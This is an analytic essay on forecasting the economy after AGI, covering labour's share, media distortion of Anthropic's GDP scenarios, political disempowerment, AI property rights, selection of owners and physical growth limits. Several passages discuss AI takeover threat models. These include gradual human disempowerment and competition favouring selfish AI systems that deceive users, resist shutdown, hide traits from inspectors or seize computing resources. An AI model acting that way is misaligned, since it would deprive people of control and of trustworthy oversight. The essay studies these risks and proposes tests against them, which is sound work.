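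Kulveit's criticism of economists doesn't need such a chain. He only has to show that at least one of a model's assumptions fails, and he doesn't have to say which. But he takes on the burden Krier describes when he predicts what will happen instead.

Krier's objection also applies to forecasts that little will change. In the same discussion, Albrecht admitted he had no good intuition for what would happen across galaxies in a thousand years, so he thought it reasonable to build from the basics of economics. Mowshowitz doubted that even "wealth" and "consumption" would keep their present meanings. A forecaster who assumes that property, firms and prices will all survive is also relying on a conjunction, which is easy to miss because these institutions are familiar.

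In his essay *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how such calculations go wrong. He cites the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won.

Yudkowsky identifies several errors in this kind of reasoning. The forecaster should estimate the chance of each stage given that the earlier ones went well, and people rarely adjust enough for this. For example, a candidate who has won the early primaries is stronger than people thought before the primaries began. Some routes to the outcome may also skip stages. And people tend to give middling probabilities to anything they are asked about, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look nearly impossible.

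Kulveit's calculation has the same form. Suppose an economist's first assumption has a 60 percent chance of holding. If it holds, the world is probably fairly similar to the one economists know, so the second has a 70 percent chance, the third 80, the fourth 90 and the remaining six 95 each. The chance that all ten hold is then 22 percent, about 37 times Kulveit's figure. These numbers are invented, as his are, but they show that the result depends mostly on how much each assumption that holds should raise our confidence in the next, which he doesn't discuss.

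Despite Yudkowsky's warning, forecasters still need to multiply probabilities. A forecast that requires ten things to happen is never more likely than the least likely of them, and Krier is right that vivid stories about the future make this easy to forget.

### One chain or several views

Kulveit's arithmetic assumes that a forecast depends entirely on one model. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, you break a question into parts, make your best guess about each, and accept the conclusion the guesses together lead to. In cluster thinking, you look at the question from several perspectives and weigh what each implies, limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count, however extreme its conclusion.

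Combining independent perspectives can be much more reliable than relying on a single chain of reasoning. An argument with three independent steps, each 70 percent likely to be right, holds 34 percent of the time. If three independent perspectives each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right 78 percent of the time.

Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for generating ideas and explaining reasoning, and cluster thinking for deciding what to do. In cluster thinking, a model with doubtful assumptions keeps some value as one perspective among several. But combining perspectives doesn't help if they share the same errors. Restrepo, Korinek and Suh, and Growiec and colleagues all find that labour's share of income collapses once machines can do all essential work. None of their models includes AI systems that own capital for their own purposes,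 so another model of the same kind would add little to a forecast of whether people will be well off. A historian's account of how groups without economic power have fared might add more, even if it were cruder.

The weights in cluster thinking are hard to explain or check, so an analyst who dislikes a conclusion can always give the perspective behind it a little less weight. Someone who writes out a chain of assumptions at least shows critics where to attack it.

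### How a conditional result loses its condition

Kulveit compares the spread of economists' conclusions without their assumptions to a motte-and-bailey castle, whose inhabitants lived in an open courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. The mathematics is the motte, and the broader claims in summaries and social media posts are the bailey.

The finance professor Paul Pfleiderer described a similar pattern in *Chameleons* (2014), a paper on the misuse of theoretical models in finance and economics. A model becomes a chameleon when its assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny. When somebody questions the assumptions, its defenders answer that it is only a model. One of his examples is a model by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz in which banks do best when they rely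 very heavily on debt. That result matters a good deal to regulators deciding how much of banks' funding must come from shareholders. But the model assumes that banks can get rid of the risk in their assets, and real banks have failed because they couldn't.

Pfleiderer proposes checking a model's assumptions against what we already know about the world before drawing real-world conclusions from the model. He thinks economists can find assumptions to support almost any result they want, so a valid derivation doesn't show that a model's conclusions apply to the world.

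Chameleons can arise without any fault in the original work. Korinek and colleagues, for example, presented their three September 2026 scenarios only as conditional forecasts. In the extreme scenario, GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030 (in 2025 prices). The public version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, explains that this would probably require rapid adoption across knowledge work and AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It adds that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

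The first reports presented all three scenarios. Axios wrote of "radically different paths," and Fortune's headline was *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute that published the research, said he expected AI to become extremely good but to enter the economy more slowly than people think, so he doubted one of the conditions for the extreme scenario.

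Five weeks later, on 17 October, Clark gave a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok. He published the speech in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), where he wrote that he wanted to tell economists, bankers and policymakers to expect significant, rapid change. According to the Financial Express, he cited an internal model in which American output climbs to $44 trillion in 2030, provided that AI spreads through the economy within the next year. He stated that condition, but he had recently thought it unlikely to be met, and the figure came from the most extreme of the three scenarios. He may have changed his mind about adoption in between.

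News outlets then varied in how much of the condition they kept:

- The Financial Express wrote that the figure "is not a prediction" and explained all three scenarios. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) put the condition in its headline.
- The Reuters account, as it appeared in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), described a model "forecasting that under certain conditions" output could rise by almost 50 percent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) mentioned the extreme scenario only in the article, below a headline that presented the figure as Clark's expectation.
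- The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* had "Anthropic model forecasts" in its headline and didn't mention any scenarios. Neither did BOL News, in *Anthropic: AI Fuels US Economic Boom to $44T by 2030*.

Six reports are too few to estimate how often journalists drop conditions, but they show how much information readers can lose. Both outlets that left out the scenarios also wrote that AI could "nearly double" the economy, although growth from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is a 47 percent increase.

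Even the accurate reports that GDP would rise almost 50 percent can mislead, because the economy would also grow without AI. The extreme scenario puts GDP 32.4 percent above the path without AI, which implies a baseline of about $33.5 trillion in 2030. Even if every condition of that scenario holds, AI accounts for roughly $11 trillion of the $14 trillion increase.

The explanation for the growth changed too. Clark told his audience that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, and several outlets linked the figure to scientific breakthroughs. In the model, faster research contributes very little. Nearly all of the extra output comes from automating existing knowledge work and the investment that goes with it, and in the extreme scenario AI creates no new tasks for people. Clark may be right about science, and more than one reviewer of the draft thought the model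 underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. But the $44.4 trillion figure isn't evidence for his view, and if he is right, GDP would be different.

Turning the scenarios into an unconditional forecast requires probabilities, which Korinek and colleagues did not provide. A reader who gave the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent would expect a GDP of $35.8 trillion. With chances of 20, 30 and 50 percent, expected GDP would be $39.9 trillion. A reader who saw only the $44 trillion figure, described as "Anthropic model forecasts", would have no reason to think that anybody had considered the other scenarios.

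These reports also support the commenter's side of the argument about caveats. EconoTimes included a warning in its headline, "in Extreme AI Scenario," where ten assumptions would not have fit. Readers can gather from "extreme" that the outcome is unusual, but they can't tell that it depends on how fast businesses adopt AI.

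## What political economy and evolution add

Trammell and Patel's forecast of who will be rich assumes that people will keep owning capital and receiving its income. Whether they do depends partly on the law and on who has the power to change it. Political economy is the study of how economic and political power shape each other. Tax and property laws affect who gets rich, and rich people and firms influence those laws. Most of the models described so far hold the laws fixed, so they can't show what happens when economic changes alter the government.

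Two works from 2025 try to trace that effect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AGI to oil, which can make a government rich while its people stay poor. Together they describe a chain of four steps:

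1. Human labour loses its value, because machines do the same work for less.
2. Governments and firms need people less, whether as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or officials.
3. People lose bargaining power, because strikes and revolts no longer cost the powerful much.
4. The laws that protect people, including property law, weaken, because whoever gains from changing them meets less resistance.

### Why governments invest in people

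Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a year of schooling costs the government $12,000 and raises the pupil's later pay by $4,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $1,200 a year, or $48,000 over a forty-year career. If machines shrink the pay rise to $400, it gets back only $4,800 and loses money on every pupil. It might still run schools because parents vote or officials care about children, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

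Drago and Laine expect governments to rely less on income tax and more on taxing AI companies. They suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start looking like those of oil states. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

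Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government can't treat its population too badly when its soldiers and police come from that population, because they may refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow the government. With AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government would need fewer recruits and could break up a protest before it grew.

Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing the owners of AI and paying everybody an income, would work only as long as the government remained willing to support people. People who live on wages can withhold work and taxes from a government they dislike, but people who live on government payments can't, and the government can threaten to stop paying them.

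### Where the chain could break

**Labour may keep its value.** The chain starts when governments and firms can do without workers, which is a much bigger change than a fall in the labour share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labour share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it somewhat would raise wages. A fall from 60 to 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, therefore need not start the chain. But if the chain did start, people would get little warning from wages. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages peak shortly before they collapse, so people's bargaining power might also be greatest shortly before they lose it.

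Voters could also step in early. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that people shut out of a boom will be furious and "may well stop the boom from arriving at all." In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) turns this into a general criticism of gradual disempowerment scenarios. He points out that every feedback in them makes things worse, while in the history of technology people have also organised and pushed back.

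This is a good objection. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but mostly answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička, however, expects major social conflict, so his argument makes the future harder to predict without making it much safer. Anger also doesn't always lead to redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research suggesting that exposure to automation moves voters towards right-wing populist parties, which often don't support wider welfare payments.

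*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which AI eliminates skilled jobs, demand for mass-produced goods falls, and the owners of capital suffer too. But owners would gain from paying people to be customers only if mass production also made the owners' own goods much cheaper. Otherwise, if owners pay $100 in tax and the recipients spend it all on goods that cost $60 to make, the owners get back a $40 profit and are $60 worse off than if they had kept the money. Drago and Laine think owners would instead trade land, energy and computing power among themselves and spend the proceeds on projects of their own, such as colonising Mars.

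People may keep their bargaining power. Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much the rulers feared being overthrown.

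*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) puts the same idea into a formal model, in which an elite shares just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. If AI policing cuts what each person could expect to gain by revolting from $10,000 a year to $1,000, the elite's yearly payment to each person also falls from $10,000 to $1,000. Because the threat of revolt comes and goes, people can't trust the elite's promises to keep sharing unless those promises become part of an institution, such as the right to vote. The paper cites evidence that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution was high.

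Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people for long, since a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every plot. They put more hope in democracy. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already strong democracies did not. Norway saved its oil money in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise answers the fear of disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

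This is the best evidence against the chain, but it comes from countries that still needed workers. In Norway, for example, about 70 percent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil. Nobody has seen a democracy last for decades while its government needed almost nothing from its citizens. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* raises the worry that democracy flourished after industrialisation partly because elites needed literate, urban workers, who could also organise strikes.

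**Alignment may not be enough.** Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider alignment, meaning that AI systems do what people want, necessary for people to benefit from full automation, because they expect competition to force firms to hand their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it isn't sufficient. An AI police force that always obeys its commander is aligned with the commander, but it removes the chance that officers will refuse an unjust order. Alignment would prevent this only if the systems served ordinary citizens or refused such orders. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar, AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

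### Why AI systems might respect property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people might keep what they own even if they lose their jobs and influence in a world where AI systems are stronger than they are. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they would also have something to lose if property stopped being safe.

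Assadi's example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all, and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they don't mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next and stop investing. He also cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, he says Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

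For the argument to work, AI systems must prefer ordinary property law to every alternative, and Assadi considers three:

- **One AI owns everything.** If a single system outgrew everybody else, it would have no partners to frighten. This would probably require AI to improve its own software in a runaway loop, to which Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance.
- **Only the best coordinators own things.** AI systems that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property law. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties hide information and can't bind their future selves. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and it still doesn't take his ice cream.
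- **Only AI systems own things.** Assadi thinks AI systems would have little reason to unite against people unless people denied them rights.

Filan's main objection is that people would no longer resemble Alaskans. If people produced nothing, AI systems could adopt the rule that only the productive keep their property, and no productive AI would feel threatened. Assadi answers that each kind of AI expects a better kind to make it obsolete, so it will want a rule that protects the obsolete. This works only if AI progress continues and AI systems care about what they will own after they stop being useful. Filan adds that stronger AI systems could run copies of themselves on the computers they seized, which makes conquest more tempting for them than for people. Assadi replies that weaker systems could destroy their own computers before they were seized.

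Assadi concedes that seizing everything has sometimes benefited those who did it. The hardest case for his argument is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the two societies were technologically very far apart and the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that property is safest if AI systems enter the economy gradually and in many varieties. Growiec and Prettner are less hopeful that this variety would last, because software can be copied perfectly and one system could turn a small lead into dominance.

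The argument gives some reason to expect AI systems to respect ownership as such, but much less reason to expect people to keep a large share. Assadi's own account of American history includes a middle course, in which Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and the government could acquire most of it without harming them. Such a policy, carried out by treaty, would not have frightened other landowners.

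Kulveit and colleagues suggest the opposite, a law limiting what AI systems may own, although they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. If both sides are right, a country has to choose between AI systems that have no stake in its laws and AI systems that can accumulate wealth faster than people.

### What the political argument changes

The political argument undermines Restrepo's guarantee about total wages. The guarantee relies on workers being able to set up a zone without AGI, for which they would need land and energy that nobody else could take. The argument predicts that workers would lose the power to keep that land and energy. It also weakens Trammell and Patel's forecast of who inherits, and any assumption that a government will replace lost wages because it can afford to.

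Adding political economy does not change the forecasts that output will grow quickly and that the capital share will approach 100 percent, since neither depends on who runs the government. It also does not change near-term estimates such as Acemoglu's, because they describe an economy that still needs nearly all its workers.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex legislation becomes. These measures would show whether people are losing direct influence, but not whether governments then treat them worse. A better test would compare countries as taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue. If schools, benefits and voting rights held up as well where that share fell fastest as they did elsewhere, even in countries where protest had become hopeless, that would be evidence against the claim that people lose bargaining power as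 they become less useful.

Forecasters still disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes AGI breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very bad. Nobody has traced this disagreement to particular inputs, as one can for the productivity forecasts.

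### How markets select owners

People could lose most of the world's wealth even if every law stayed the same. Armen Alchian's 1950 paper "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" describes a mechanism that could cause this. Managers often can't know which plan will make the most profit, but firms that lose money close, so the survivors look as if they had been planned well. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the travellers will be a day later without knowing their reasons.

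Lawrence Blume and David Easley later showed in "If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?" (2006) that when people can trade insurance against every risk, wealth ends up with those who are most patient and have the most accurate beliefs. Attitudes to risk don't affect which investors survive in the long run.

Saving has the simplest effect. Suppose two owners start with $1 million each and earn 10 percent a year. If one spends half of the return and the other spends a tenth, the first fortune grows by 5 percent a year and the second by 9 percent.

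| Years | Spends half | Spends a tenth | Second owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 25 | $3.4 million | $8.6 million | 72% |
| 50 | $11.5 million | $74 million | 87% |
| 100 | $131 million | $5.5 billion | 98% |

Better prediction, like saving more, tends to increase an investor's share of wealth over time. Suppose each year some new technology has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. One investor knows this and puts 60 percent of her money on success and 40 percent on failure. Another thinks the odds are even and splits his money equally. Both buy at the same prices and spend the same fraction of their wealth. Each success multiplies her wealth relative to his by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 years with 60 successes, she is about 7.5 times as rich as he is. Misjudging the odds by ten points costs him as much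 as spending an extra 2 percent of his wealth every year.

If the first owner is a family and the second is an AI-run trust like the science foundation in Kulveit's example, the trust ends up with nearly all the wealth. Families have children who divide the fortune and sometimes waste it, while the trust never dies, has no heirs, and probably predicts better than the family. The same happens if the second owner is an AI system with the property rights Assadi proposes. Such a system would be safe from expropriation and would not need to expropriate anyone.

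Monasteries in medieval England were owners like this, since they didn't die or divide their estates among children. Edward I restricted gifts of land to the Church in 1279, and Henry VIII took the monasteries' land in the 1530s. Modern law can slow the process less violently. For example, American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. In the table, a 5 percent payout would cut the second owner's growth to 5 percent, and the two fortunes would stay equal.

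Patient owners can also lose their dominance when growth is fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners started out strong but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs because the new wealth came from things the landowners didn't own. Blume and Easley's theorem doesn't settle who wins in an explosion of growth, because it assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. In an economy that keeps growing, the outcome also depends on how willing owners are to put off spending as they get richer. The arithmetic of the table still holds for any two owners who earn the same return.

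Albrecht points out that labour's share can stop falling once machines earn too little for savers, but selection can overturn this conclusion or lower the level at which the share settles. In the earlier formula, an extra machine always earns at least 20 percent of its price. If machines lose 18 percent of their value a year and savers want a 5 percent return, they stop adding machines when earnings fall to 23 percent, which leaves labour 13 percent of income. But an owner content with a 1 percent return needs only 19 percent, so it never stops adding machines. However little that owner starts with, it eventually owns nearly everything, and labour's share goes to zero. If machines lose 30 percent a year, even this owner stops, and labour keeps 35 percent of income instead of 43.

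This argument strengthens the forecast of extreme inequality but removes the assumption that the winners will be human families. It would be weakened if long-lived trusts that reinvest nearly everything and earn ordinary returns still failed to gain a larger share of wealth over several decades. That would mean that taxes, mismanagement or politics regularly undo the compounding.

### Selection among AI systems

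Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the same logic to the character of AI systems in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). He argues that competition will tend to favour selfish systems, which gain resources and influence at people's expense, and that this could end in human extinction. Selection of this kind needs three conditions:

- **Variation.** AI systems have to differ in ways that matter. Developers already release many models, and users adapt them further.
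- **Inheritance.** New systems have to resemble the successful ones. Copies do so exactly, and newer models can learn from older ones' output.
- **Competition.** Some variants have to spread faster than others because of how they differ, for instance because firms buy more copies of them.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of inheritance. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then easily slip into the same persona. The persona did little harm, and companies now usually train it out, but nobody intended it to spread.

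All three conditions can hold without selfish systems winning, because the result depends on what the competition rewards. Suppose 1 percent of AI systems are selfish and multiply 10 percent faster each round than the rest. They become the majority after about 48 rounds. If inspectors find and remove 5 percent of them each round, that takes about 104 rounds. If inspectors remove 10 percent, the selfish systems die out, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1. Imperfect inspection is enough here, unlike in Ely and Szentes's model, as long as it catches more than one in eleven selfish systems each round.

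Dogs vary, inherit traits and compete, and they are friendlier than wolves because people chose which ones to breed. Similarly, competition may favour honest and obedient AI systems as long as people choose which ones to copy. The comparison stops working once AI systems do the choosing, or once a system can hide the trait people are checking for. Hendrycks proposes designing AI systems' motives carefully, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Assadi expects the first AI systems to be easy to align, but still thinks their values will drift as some kinds make more copies than others. This is one reason he wants property law to protect people later.

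If Hendrycks is right, narrow models that assume machines keep doing what their owners want describe only an early period, though their forecasts of output and the labour share may still hold. To test the argument, researchers could compare generations of widely used AI models on unwanted traits, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, while checking that the models aren't simply hiding them. If the traits became rarer as competition intensified, selection would be working in people's favour.

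Governments also compete, which weakens the hope that democracies will break the political chain. Drago and Laine describe research on how weapons changed ancient states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and inequality fell. Drago and Laine fear that AI will concentrate power as bronze did, and that a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everybody an income will fall behind countries that don't.

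This would happen only if such taxes slowed growth a good deal, and it isn't clear that they would. A government that taxed only what the owners would otherwise have spent on themselves would leave investment unchanged. Drago and Laine's fear would look mistaken if countries with generous payments kept pace with their rivals in output and military strength for a decade or two after machines had taken over most work.

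## What physics and computational complexity add

Kulveit also names computational complexity and "even physics and philosophy" among the fields economists may need after AGI, but he doesn't develop them in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. Physics limits how fast and how large an economy of machines could grow. Computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem needs, bears on whether anybody could plan such an economy and whether its markets would reach the equilibria economists assume.

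### How fast machines could copy themselves

Workers' long-run share of income depends partly on how quickly machines can make more machines. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimated that speed for a world in which AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, but physical technology is otherwise the same as today.

Davidson and Hadshar base one of their estimates on American manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If these manufacturers made only more buildings and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI managers to make factories two to four times as productive. The calculation leaves out labour costs, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for them.

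The calculation also ignores wear. These factories produce 48 percent of their own value each year (2.6 ÷ 5.4). Assuming new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in 1.8 years if it loses 10 percent of its value annually, and in 3.8 years if it loses 30 percent, as graphics chips may. The 48 percent is still more than the 35 percent that savers needed in the earlier example of fast-wearing machines. If earnings stayed that high as machines multiplied, savers would never stop adding them, and labour's share would fall towards zero.

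The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost is based on a robot factory that lasts for many years. If the robot population doubles every year, existing factories soon become too small, and somebody has to pay for new ones. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this and for cheap AI engineers, and again arrive at about a year. They aren't very sure of it, since their appendix ends by suggesting "a few years".

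Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from different data. The official US input-output tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Binder used them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and firms reinvested everything. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years.

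Binder holds technology fixed, which probably makes the estimate too slow. He also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could operate any robot, which is less certain. He thinks the first doubling would take longer because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

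Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve every one to five doublings of production, and each halving would double the growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves every three doublings, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The total approaches six years as the doublings continue, so the arithmetic gives infinitely many robots in six years.

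Limited energy would eventually stop the number of robots from growing. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, and that each needs 100 watts, as a human body does. That is enough for 10¹⁴ robots, or more than 10,000 per person. Reaching that number from today's 100,000 or so would take about 30 doublings, and the last few would take 17 hours each.

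Davidson and Hadshar defend such speeds by noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this sort of comparison weak evidence and asks for engineering estimates of particular technologies instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites even faster growth, including a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes, but bacteria can't build industrial facilities such as steelworks.

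A forecaster hardly needs to settle this. If no doubling can take less than six weeks, robots reach the energy limit after about eight years instead of six. The length of the first doubling matters much more. If it is three years instead of one, robots reach the limit after about 19 years.

Forecasts for the next few years depend on more ordinary obstacles, such as the supply of parts and the time it takes to build factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that firms made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's supply of certain precision gearboxes would be enough for about 500,000 a year. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030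 clearly achievable. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, because they think this would matter only after firms had deployed many of them.

A rise in the number of robots wouldn't by itself show that robots had started copying themselves. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that androids would have to increase by 73.5 percent a year, or double every 15 months, to match the human population by 2050. It points out that factories staffed by people could in principle achieve this. To tell whether machines were copying themselves, a forecaster would have to look at how much of the work in robot factories, and in the mines and plants that supply them, still needed people.

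### How long growth in energy use can last

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. A planet radiates more when it is warmer, so extra heat raises its temperature until the two balance. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express this in a formula. For Earth, with an average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) and 238 watts of absorbed sunlight per square metre, it becomes

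warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

People currently produce about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Multiplying energy use by 500 would warm it by about 6 °C. Research that Balbi and Lingam cite suggests that a rapid rise of that size might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. Multiplying energy use by 10,800 would bring the average temperature to the boiling point of water. The time this takes is

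years = ln(limit ÷ today's use) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table shows when energy use would equal the whole output of the Sun, about 19 trillion times today's use.

| Yearly growth in energy use | 6 °C warmer | Boiling | Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 314 years | 469 years | 1,544 years |
| 3% | 210 years | 314 years | 1,034 years |
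| 15% | 44 years | 66 years | 219 years |
| 100% | 9 years | 13 years | 44 years |

These times depend on the logarithm of the limit, so errors in the limit change them little. If the true limit were twice as high, the date would come 23 years later at 3 percent growth and one year later at 100 percent. Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* contains an older version of the calculation, in which a physicist tells an economist that 2.3 percent growth would boil the planet in about 400 years. The formula gives 408 years.

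Using the wrong growth rate causes much larger errors. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, leave out the greenhouse effect but get almost the same times until boiling, 333 years at 3 percent annual growth and 67 years at 15 percent. The 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, which they apply to all energy use. But they estimate that AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's part grows by 15 percent a year, boiling comes at least 28 years later. They also note that higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and other forces could slow the growth first. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and they call solar collectors in space "the obvious next step."

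Solar power on the ground would help a little. Panels use sunlight that mostly would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add heat only by reflecting less than the ground did. On Balbi and Lingam's figures, they add at most 30 percent as much heat as nuclear plants supplying the same energy. Switching from nuclear to solar would delay any given temperature by about 40 years if energy use grows 3 percent a year, but by less than two years if it doubles annually. Davidson and Hadshar's 10¹⁴ robots would use roughly 500 times as much energy as people do today, so they would warm the planet by about 6 °C on nuclear power and by up to 2 °C on solar.

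None of this directly limits GDP, because people can learn to produce more with the same energy. If GDP grows by 3 percent a year and output per unit of energy by 1.5 percent, energy use grows by about 1.5 percent, and boiling takes about 630 years instead of 314. Malani combined simple economic and physical models in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* and found that, for plausible inputs, waste heat either never stops growth or does so within a few hundred years.

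### Whether we know the limits

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that today's growth can't last another ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his arithmetic. An economy that doubles every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in that time. The galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹³⁰ times as much as the whole world produces now.

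*This Can't Go On* reproduces a comment in which the philosopher Toby Ord objects that there may be a limit even if we don't know what it is. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has finitely many distinguishable states, which would put a ceiling on the value of its contents. This doesn't tell us how high the ceiling is, so Ord is right, although a ceiling of 10¹³⁰ times today's economy for every atom is hard to take seriously.

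The argument came up again in the discussion of Trammell and Patel's essay. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Cote, who objected to forecasts full of robots, rockets and Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around the Sun). Cote compared them to a forecast from 1850 that any country without coal would be desperately poor two hundred years later. He thinks physics is far from complete and technology has barely begun. Hanson replied that we know much more than people did in 1850, that the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics will more likely than not continue to bind us, and that we roughly know the main sources of usable energy. Mowshowitz agrees with Hanson, barring an unexpected discovery in physics.

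Cote's example supports a narrower claim than the one he makes. A forecaster in 1850 would have been wrong about coal, but physicists were formulating the laws of thermodynamics at about that time, and those laws still hold. Hanson's claim that we know the main sources of energy is weaker, because nobody in 1850 knew about nuclear power. That uncertainty matters for predicting which resources will make their owners rich, but it doesn't affect the waste-heat limit, which applies to any source that adds heat to the planet.

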